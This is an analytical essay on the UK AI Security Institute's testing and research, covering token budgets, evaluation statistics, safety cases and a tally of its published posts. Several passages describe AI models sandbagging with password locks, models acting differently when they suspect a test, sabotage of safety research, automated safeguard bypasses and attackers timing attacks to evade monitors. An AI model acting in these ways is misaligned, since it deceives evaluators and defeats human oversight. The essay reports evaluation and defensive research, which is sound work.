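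The simplest example is the limit on how many tokens a model may use. Until late 2025, a low limit had little effect on cyber test results, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI and the testing company Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, but a reliable score takes many runs.

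The token limit also affects forecasts. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI paper, reports that this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. At the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the 4.7-month estimate were out by that much, the true doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and the tasks models can complete would become about 17 times longer in a year instead of 6 times.

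Bigger inference-compute budgets help only in some cases, and someone has to find out which. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets testers typically use with much larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
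| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains also depended on whether the researchers told the model when an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure may be the better guide for cyber tests, because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, while someone asking a medical question often doesn't find out whether the answer was right.

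More worryingly, a model may deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time trying to find the two sandbaggers, but missed one and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it caught the one it had missed but still got three of the five wrong.

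The researchers did find that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the kind of question in the test restored its full performance. This sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was a poor way to tell which ones were, but a tester mainly wants to know what a model can do. It may work less well on a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own, because password-locked models like those in the experiment are probably easier to unlock. AISI often can't train the unreleased models it tests, and this experiment gives it a specific reason to ask developers for permission.

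### Working out how much a result shows

When runs are expensive, testers can do fewer of them, and a small number of runs can easily mislead. A model with a 14% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task would still fail 20 times out of 20 in about 5% of such tests. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row. At $10 a run, this would cost $3,000 for one task and more than $210,000 for the 71 tasks in AISI's main cyber suite. Even a 1% chance might be worrying, since an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

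Repeated attempts at the same few tasks give testers less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks, because results on the same task tend to be similar. If a model tries 10 tasks 10 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 attempts give only about as much information as 18 independent ones. For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is then about 23 percentage points either way instead of 10. Testers who average the scores first and then apply a standard statistical test can miss this extra uncertainty. AISI's *HiBayES* describes free software that keeps track of which attempts belong to which task and which tasks belong to which subject.

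Many testers also use AI models to mark answers, and some studies have found that these markers give higher marks to longer answers and to models from their own family. Such biases would be a serious problem in a comparison between companies. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents a method for estimating how a marker's scores differ from those of human graders while also using the scores to compare models.

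Statistics can save money too. In August 2026, AISI released a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when success is very rare, because a single success may be what the tester is looking for. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool cut 57% to 97% of planned runs on public tests without affecting the scores. It will save less when the tester had planned only a few runs, as is likely for the longest cyber tasks, though each run it cuts there saves more money.

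Most of these methods are adapted from statistics that other sciences have used for decades. A body that only ran tests could download AISI's software and hire a few statisticians, so this research is a stronger argument for employing experts than for running a large research programme.

### Finding weaknesses that known attacks miss

A routine test of safeguards uses attacks the tester already knows. The developer may also know these attacks and have blocked them, but a determined criminal will look for new ones. The Trends Report describes a system that took an expert more than seven hours to break. A one-hour test would have missed its serious weakness.

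AISI has little time to invent new kinds of attack once it has a model. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute designs its tests, has them reviewed and drafts its reports before it gets access. This is partly why it could publish results on Mythos within six days. Research to improve a test therefore has to be done before AISI gets access, often before anyone knows which model the test will be used on.

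Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute developed AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, to study whether AI agents would refuse them. They found that leading models helped surprisingly often, even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. The institute then added AgentHarm to its pre-release tests, along with private tasks that developers can't train on. In February 2026, it announced an automated method for finding widely applicable ways around the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Companies and universities do similar research, but a tester who waited for them to publish would always be late to test for new weaknesses.

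### When there is nothing to test yet

Some dangers can't be tested in this way because they have not yet appeared. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving places risks on a spectrum from "present today" to "has yet to appear". Misuse of AI to make biological weapons is near the "present today" end. Developers broadly agree on how it might happen and have built safeguards against it, so AISI can attack those safeguards and report which attacks succeed.

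Loss of control of AI systems is harder to test for. Experts disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen, and when AISI began studying how to contain an untrustworthy AI, no developer had defences in place. AISI therefore had one team build simulated defences and another try to defeat them. Irving says alignment is even harder.

When tests can't settle whether a system is safe, people can at least set out the whole argument for believing it is. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries call this a safety case. According to the AI Security Institute, it has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that frontier AI is safety-critical in some uses, because a failure could kill people or cause serious damage.

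The simplest safety case says that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from 2024, shows how this would work for cyber-attacks:

1. The developer claims that releasing the model would not raise the risk of cyber-attacks to an unacceptable level.
2. It divides that risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert using the model to find weaknesses in a power network's software. If the model can't help with the easiest scenarios, it very probably can't help with harder ones.
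3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the steps of each scenario, using expert advice or trials with people to justify the choice.
4. It shows that the model fails those tasks, and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities and to check for sandbagging.

Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to challenge. Someone might accept the test results but doubt that the tasks resemble a real attack. The argument also gets weaker as models improve. A model that fails every task by a wide margin is probably harmless, but one that nearly passes may be dangerous if the tasks were slightly too hard or the testers slightly careless. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards work or, for still more capable models, that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In 2024, AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than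 those available then, so it planned to sketch parts of such arguments and look for gaps.

Organisations outside government can also write these sketches. AISI worked on the cyber template with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, and planned others with developers and with research groups such as Redwood Research. But if a company gives ministers a long argument that its new model is safe, someone in government will have to judge it. A body that had only run tests could check the evidence but might miss errors in the reasoning.

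### Learning from other people's research

An institute could get most of these benefits for less money by reading what others publish. For example, Lyptus Research also found that larger token budgets greatly improve performance on hacking tasks, and an institute that did no research could have copied its method.

Economists have similarly asked why companies pay for research when they could use knowledge that leaks out from their rivals. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Easily available outside knowledge might therefore lead a firm to do more research, since it needs some of its own to make use of other people's. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed this into a general idea about an organisation's ability to recognise the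 value of new outside information, take it in and use it. This ability, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the organisation already knows about related subjects.

The evidence for this is reasonably good but mostly about firms. Cohen and Levinthal cited earlier studies showing that companies with their own research were better at using outside information, and their own statistical analysis of research spending also supported the theory. But well-managed firms may be better at both research and learning, which would make research look more useful than it is. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, extend the idea to countries and use it to analyse why some catch up with richer ones and others fall behind. That makes the idea more plausible outside business, but it isn't direct evidence about government testers.

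AISI's work provides a little evidence that good testing depends on doing research. Its elicitation team both develops new techniques and tries out published ones. In May 2025, AISI reported that the team's agent had the best score on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on a software engineering test. People who had only read about the techniques would probably have done worse, since elicitation is partly learned by practice.

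But an organisation that does research may not use it. In July 2026, weeks after publishing its findings on token budgets, AISI compared open and closed models on short cyber tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Equal limits are fair in one sense, but AISI had just shown that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so the limit may have affected the size of the gap between open and closed models. AISI's April experiment on what agents could learn about their test environment also did not prevent the incident that summer. Researchers and testers seem to need to work closely together, which is an argument against putting them in separate organisations.

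Active researchers are probably more valuable to a state tester than to a company, because they may be the only people who notice when its methods are outdated. A company that fails to learn from its rivals usually loses money, and its managers notice, but a state tester with outdated methods might go on producing reassuring results for years.

### Two older public laboratories

Two older public bodies have had to divide their money between routine safety work and research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves most testing of medicines to the companies that make them and reviews the results. It also has its own laboratories, and some scientists in its centre for vaccines and other biological products both do research and review companies' applications.

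Those laboratories proved useful in 2008, when contaminated heparin, a common blood thinner, caused severe reactions and deaths. The contaminant resembled heparin so closely that the standard tests missed it. FDA scientists worked with university researchers to identify it, and the agency published better tests within months of the first reports. But the FDA had failed to inspect the Chinese factory that supplied the ingredient because it confused the factory with another one, a mistake that more research would not have prevented.

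The FDA also shows how deadlines can take staff and money from other work. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees and the agency commits to reviewing their products faster. The US General Accounting Office found in 2002 that the agency had shifted staff and money from other activities to these reviews. In 2007, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk*, a report by expert advisers to the agency, warned that the FDA's scientific base had eroded and that it could not keep up with new science. The report blamed years of growing duties without enough money, so the fees were at most part of the cause. A legal duty to test could similarly draw AISI's staff and money away from research.

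Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a laboratory in Buxton that examines equipment after accidents, does research and sells its services to industry. In 2005 the Buncefield fuel depot exploded far more violently than standard models had predicted, and the laboratory's scientists helped work out how the cloud of petrol vapour had formed and spread. Inspectors needed that knowledge to judge whether other depots were safe.

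The executive's government funding fell sharply after 2010, and the laboratory came to rely more on paying customers. Deaths from workplace accidents did not rise over the following decade. This is some evidence that cutting research does not quickly make people less safe, but the cuts covered much more than research, and the effects of losing research may take longer to appear. Such cuts would probably affect AISI sooner, because AI changes much faster than fuel depots do.

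### How much research this justifies

Someone who wants AISI to concentrate on testing can accept nearly all of this. Work on elicitation, statistics and new attacks on safeguards improves the next test, but AISI can do that work well without proving theorems about debate or running persuasion trials with 77,000 people.

The reply is mostly right about theory. If a developer argued that its model was safe because it had learned honesty through debate, the government would need only a few people who could follow the proof and check whether its assumptions held.

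Only some of AISI's social science clearly helps testing. AISI uses trials with people to decide which test scores should worry it, since a model that answers every question correctly may still be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. The persuasion research is less directly connected to testing, although AISI says it also informs work on how AI might trick people during cyber-attacks. AISI's survey of whether people want chatbots to express emotions doesn't seem to improve any test, though it may have been worth doing for another reason.

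A manager could therefore ask which test each project would change if it succeeded, but that test may not exist yet. AISI began its research on control with simulated defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using AI monitors to look for bad behaviour by their agents, and by July 2026 AISI was testing frontier companies' internal monitors. A manager who had funded only research for existing tests would have rejected the early work, and AISI would have been less prepared to test those monitors.

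## What AISI's published work shows

AISI publishes enough to check some of these arguments against its record. Over one year, only a few of its posts described work that clearly depended on the state. About half described work that depended on independence from developers, and almost any good laboratory could have produced the rest. These proportions are rough and depend heavily on how one counts access to models and advice from the security agencies.

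### How to sort the posts

The AI Security Institute published 50 posts on its blog between 27 October 2025 and 26 October 2026. Thirteen are news about partnerships, grants, meetings and plans. The other 37 report a test, present research or release something for other people to use.

A post counts here as needing the state if AISI relied on something it has because it is part of a government, such as secret expertise, official data, or access that a developer gave it for that reason. Any other post counts as needing independence if its result reflects on developers' models or safeguards, because a developer would have a reason to prefer one answer. A university or nonprofit could do that work just as credibly. The remaining posts needed neither, and a developer could have done the same work without giving readers much reason to doubt it.

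The AI Security Institute (AISI) promises recruits "priority access to top models" on its home page, but METR, a nonprofit, also gets some models early, so early access alone doesn't count as something only a state can get. The one exception is AISI's test of Mythos Preview, because so few organisations had that model.

Each post also counts as testing, research or a shared tool. Shared tools include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that other people can run on any model.

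The labels are judgements based mostly on each post's title and one-line summary, so a few are probably wrong. AISI doesn't sort its work this way and might dispute some of them.

### Five examples

Two of the examples, AgentHarm and Inspect, date from 2024 and so are not in the count, but AISI has published similar work since.

AgentHarm, AISI's public set of harmful tasks for AI agents, is a shared tool that needed an independent author. A developer writing such a benchmark might choose tasks its own model already refused, perhaps without meaning to. AgentHarm can't contain secrets, because anyone can read it, but secret expertise may well have shaped the private tasks that AISI runs alongside it.

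The April 2026 paper *Ask Don't Tell* is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. AISI found that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is, and the title suggests that asking a question works better than stating an opinion. This research didn't need a government, since a student could check the result by giving a chatbot the same 100 opinions twice, once as statements and once as questions, and counting how often it agreed. It didn't need independence from AI companies either. Although companies arguably profit from flattery and so would avoid the subject, the finding is mostly advice to users and doesn't make any one company look bad.

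AISI's test of whether models would sabotage safety research is more like an inspection. Developers increasingly use their own models to do this research, and a model that secretly sabotaged it could hide its own faults. A model may behave well if it knows it is being tested, so the test has to look real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes software that imitates ordinary use closely enough that none of the tested models could reliably tell the simulated records from records of real use.

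The researchers varied the reason for the research, the type of work, how freely the model could act and whether it faced replacement. Souly discusses the test's limits, including the range of scenarios and the chance that models realise they are being tested. The second limit is serious, because GPT-6.2 Astra often suspected a test in AISI's later work. The test needed an independent tester because a developer has an obvious stake in the answer. That tester didn't have to be a government institute, since METR could run a similar test.

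Inspect, AISI's shared testing software, manages prompts, tools and long conversations, and can have one model mark another's answers. Plenty of companies and universities could write such software. But people may be more willing to adopt Inspect because a neutral body owns it. OpenAI, for example, might hesitate to build its tests on Anthropic's software. Wide adoption helps because results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same program.

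RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, is hard to categorise. According to Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, in *RealityTest*, earlier tests typically used only English, relied on machine-written questions and left out speech. The new benchmark draws on the ways real people ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. AISI's *RealityTest* post connects the subject with fraud and impersonation, and with customer service calls on which people expect to reach a person.

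RealityTest counts as a shared tool that needed independence, because a company that sells customer service bots would probably prefer a test that its bots pass. That seems the most important consideration, but there is a case for other labels. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether it is human, so perhaps the work needed nothing special. Governments are also paying more attention to disclosure, and a regulator might one day want an official test. Calling RealityTest research rather than a shared tool would be reasonable too.

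### The counts

| | Testing | Research | Shared tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed the state | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Needed independence | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Needed neither | 1 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 6 | 37 |

The next table shows where each post went, so that readers can move any they disagree with.

| Label | Posts |
|---|---|
| State, testing | Mythos Preview's cyber abilities; the Trends Report |
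| State, research | AI for cyber defence, with the NCSC; how much AI helps with fraud and cybercrime |
| Independence, testing | GPT-5.5's cyber abilities; GPT-6 Astra's attacks on suppliers; Kimi K3; open and closed models; the growth of cyber abilities; multi-step cyber-attacks; cheating in tests; sabotage of safety research; misalignment in three Claude models; companies' internal monitors; the July incident; rebuilding biological tools |
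| Independence, research | Causes of the July incident; whether oversight will get harder; automated attacks on safeguards; AI and workers' productivity; political persuasion |
| Independence, shared tools | RealityTest; SandboxEscapeBench |
| Neither, testing | What an agent could learn about its test environment |
| Neither, research | *Ask Don't Tell*; filtering data for protein models; finding security flaws in AISI's own platform; two studies of computing budgets in tests; how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour; uses of 177,000 agent tools; monitoring coding agents; detecting sandbagging |
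| Neither, shared tools | Transect; the tool for stopping tests early; the Engineering Playbook; a guide to Inspect Scout |

Of the 15 tests, 14 needed either the state or independence, while 9 of the 16 pieces of research needed neither. This gives some support to the view that AISI should concentrate on testing, because developers could not credibly do most of its tests themselves. It gives less support to the claim that the tester must be a public body, because 12 of those 14 tests needed only independence.

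The four posts that did need the state needed it for different reasons. The cyber defence work clearly counts because it was a joint effort with the NCSC. The fraud study tried to measure how much text-based models can help with three complicated kinds of fraud and cybercrime. It counts because the AI Security Institute studies crime with help from the Home Office and the police. The Trends Report counts because of its chemistry and biology tests.

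About a third of the 37 posts are mainly about hacking, where secret knowledge gives the state a modest advantage. Only two are mainly about biology, where that advantage is probably large. Secrecy explains much of the difference, but the public record would look the same if AISI did little work on biology.

Work that others could have done can still be worth doing. The studies of computing budgets and sandbagging, for example, can improve AISI's own tests. *Ask Don't Tell* and the survey of 177,000 agent tools are harder to defend that way. In March, AISI used the survey to show what tasks AI agents perform today, which a government would like to know. But a university could have collected the same information, and a developer could have added its own records of how customers use its agents.

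A follow-up study is sometimes useful even on a subject that anyone could study. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on work with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, on filtering harmful material out of a model's training data. The researchers found that filtering could resist later attempts to retrain the model for harm ten times better than defences added after training. AISI's October 2026 study of protein models was less encouraging, because the protection might not survive further training. Someone who had read only the earlier paper might have trusted filtering too much.

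### What happens if doubtful posts move

| How generously one counts the state's help | Needed the state | Needed independence | Needed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only joint work with a security agency | 1 | 22 | 14 |
| Main count | 4 | 19 | 14 |
| Main count, plus special access and government partners | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| All of those, plus every study using AISI's cyber tests and both biology studies | 21 | 5 | 11 |

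Nine posts move in the third row. AISI may have relied on special access for its tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It may also have done so for its two rounds of alignment tests, since the November 2025 round included an early copy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Testing companies' internal monitors certainly required the companies' cooperation. Two more posts cover the July incident, which resulted from cyber tests that AISI ran on models with some safety filters switched off. AISI had government partners for the other two, working with the American institute on Kimi K3 and with the Future of Work Unit on the productivity study.

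This row is probably too generous. Anyone could download Kimi K3, and nothing suggests that an American agency's help made it easier to test. A business school could have run the productivity study. METR has also seen plenty of the developers' internal material. But a developer may sometimes say yes to AISI because refusing a government would look bad, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

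The last row goes further and assumes that secret expertise shaped everything AISI publishes about hacking and biology. The NCSC helps AISI choose its cyber scenarios, but that advice may have changed a test only slightly, and the studies of computing budgets would have reached much the same conclusion with any set of difficult hacking tasks. Even under this assumption, 16 of the 37 posts needed nothing from the state.

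The true figure is probably between 4 and 13, or from about a tenth to about a third of the published work. The line between "independence" and "neither" is also uncertain. If neutral ownership is part of what makes a tool useful, the four tools under "neither" would move to "independence", which would then have 23 posts and leave 10 under "neither".

The count also leaves out the 13 news posts, which makes the state's role look smaller and gives less credit to AISI's power to convene. The posts include a joint statement with Germany, an agreement with Australia's institute and summaries of two meetings of an international network on AI measurement. A university could attend such meetings, but it could hardly sign an agreement on Britain's behalf.

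### Who uses the work

A post about work that needed the state achieves little if nobody acts on it. The obvious place to look for evidence of use is the 2025 to 2026 annual report of DSIT, AISI's former department. It gives the numbers of models tested and technical staff, and lists £240 million for the institute in DSIT's research budget for the four years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year. These figures describe AISI's size and activity, but give almost no information about what changed as a result.

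AISI was supposed to serve the department's goal of "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that goal is the share of adults who recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which was 66% in mid-2025, down from 68% a year earlier. AISI's work could improve greatly or stop completely without changing that share.

DSIT measures the influence of British research as a whole by counting citations, adjusted for subject and age. By that measure, other researchers cited British work 54% more often than the world average in 2022. None of DSIT's key indicators measures citations of AISI's work. Citations would be a weak guide to this year's output anyway, because most of the 37 posts are less than a year old and citation counts don't include cases where a minister changes a policy after reading a test.

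Reuse is better evidence than citation, because researchers have to understand AISI's work well enough to use it. The clearest examples are the two later persuasion trials that borrowed AISI's instruction and its list of political positions. Both come from research that needed independence but did not need the state.

The main public evidence that Inspect is widely used is DSIT's description of it as "an international reference point for AI evaluations", but the department was responsible for AISI at the time and gives no number of users. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write about Inspect becoming the industry's standard tool, which suggests they don't think it is yet. The number of outside organisations that run their tests on Inspect would be much better evidence. AISI might find that fairly easy to collect, at least from the developers and institutes it already works with.

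AISI has kept adding to Inspect, its evaluation software. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, and it has since published tools for testing agents safely and for reading the long records of what agents do. These additions make Inspect more useful to a small university group, which could never have built all of it. But AISI also has to maintain more software every year, which takes engineers away from other projects.

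### Whether developers change anything

The best example of a developer acting on AISI's findings is OpenAI, which fixed the weaknesses in GPT-5 that CEPA describes. OpenAI evidently hadn't found them by then, though it might have found some of them later without help.

Broader claims about AISI's effect on safeguards are harder to assess. When AISI published the Trends Report, the UK government announced that safeguards were improving and that the institute was working with companies to strengthen them. This doesn't show that the institute's work caused the improvement. Developers have their own reasons to block attacks, including avoiding bad publicity, and other outsiders also report weaknesses to them.

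AISI could settle part of this without revealing any secrets by publishing each year how many weaknesses it had reported, how many the developers had fixed within 90 days, and how many they already knew about. The last figure matters most because it would show how often AISI finds weaknesses that developers had missed. If they already knew about 80% of them, AISI would mainly be confirming the developers' own work. Combined totals would also avoid embarrassing any one company.

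AISI's influence on ministers is better documented than its influence on developers. Of the four posts about work that clearly needed the state, the one on the Mythos test has the best evidence of influence, because ministers cited the test in their April warning. There is little public evidence that the other three changed anything.

### What the count misses

The letter to Burnham shows that a list of posts can be a poor measure of influence. De Zoete and Burnikell published it on AISI's blog under "Organisation", the same heading as most of the partnership news. If the count had run to the end of November, the letter would probably have been excluded along with the announcements, although this four-page letter did more to put AISI's findings in front of Parliament than most of the research did.

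The public saw that letter only because Burnham chose to release it. AISI presumably gives ministers and developers much other advice that stays private. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for Politics Home, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents. If that is right, much of AISI's value lies in what its staff can tell officials in meetings, which would not appear in a list of its publications.

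Much of the testing is private too. AISI has tested roughly ten models a year, but only four of the year's posts are evaluations of a single named model. Some of the other results appeared in posts covering several models, and the rest presumably went only to developers and governments.

AISI's budget also suggests that the 37 posts represent a fairly small part of what it does. Its £66 million a year comes to about £1.8 million per post, far more than a short study of cloud security should cost. This figure doesn't measure efficiency, because the budget also pays for grants, computing power, private tests and advice.

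Secret work could greatly raise the share of AISI's work that needs the state. If AISI also produced 29 unpublished pieces in the year, and all of them needed the state, the share would be half instead of about a tenth. That number is quite possible for an institute of AISI's size. So although the count is reasonable evidence of what AISI publishes, it is poor evidence of whether AISI uses the state's advantages well.

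Some public work is missing as well, because AISI lists its research papers separately and not every paper gets a blog post. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal, Irving and two others, has no post. It explains that AI agents are hard to supervise because they work fast, on a large scale and in ways that are hard to see into, and because social norms and institutions don't restrain them as they do people. The paper needed neither the state nor independence, so adding such papers would probably make the state's share of the public work look even smaller.

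Many papers also have authors from several organisations, which makes it harder to know what AISI contributed. The *Science* study had equal numbers of authors from inside and outside AISI. A post on a joint paper counts here as one whole piece of AISI's work, even if a university came up with the idea and did most of the work.

The count doesn't measure quality either. The trial with nearly 77,000 people and the exercise in checking AISI's own computers each count as one post. Counting benchmarks is especially unreliable. AISI helped outside researchers review 445 benchmarks for language models, and the reviewers found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are meant to. AISI's own benchmarks may be better than average, but someone would have to examine them one by one to find out.

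The AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes does this kind of examination itself. In November 2026, it published a case study on tests of the monitors that watch AI agents. The study found that the choice of how the simulated attacker behaves can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. For instance, if the attacker attacks at every opportunity, the monitor may look good because it gets so many chances to catch something. An attacker that waits for one good opening would be a harder test.

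That case study and a software guide would each add one to a count of posts. The case study could be far more valuable if developers are relying on monitors they have tested badly. Judging its value would take an outside reviewer who knew which developers had read it and what they had changed afterwards.
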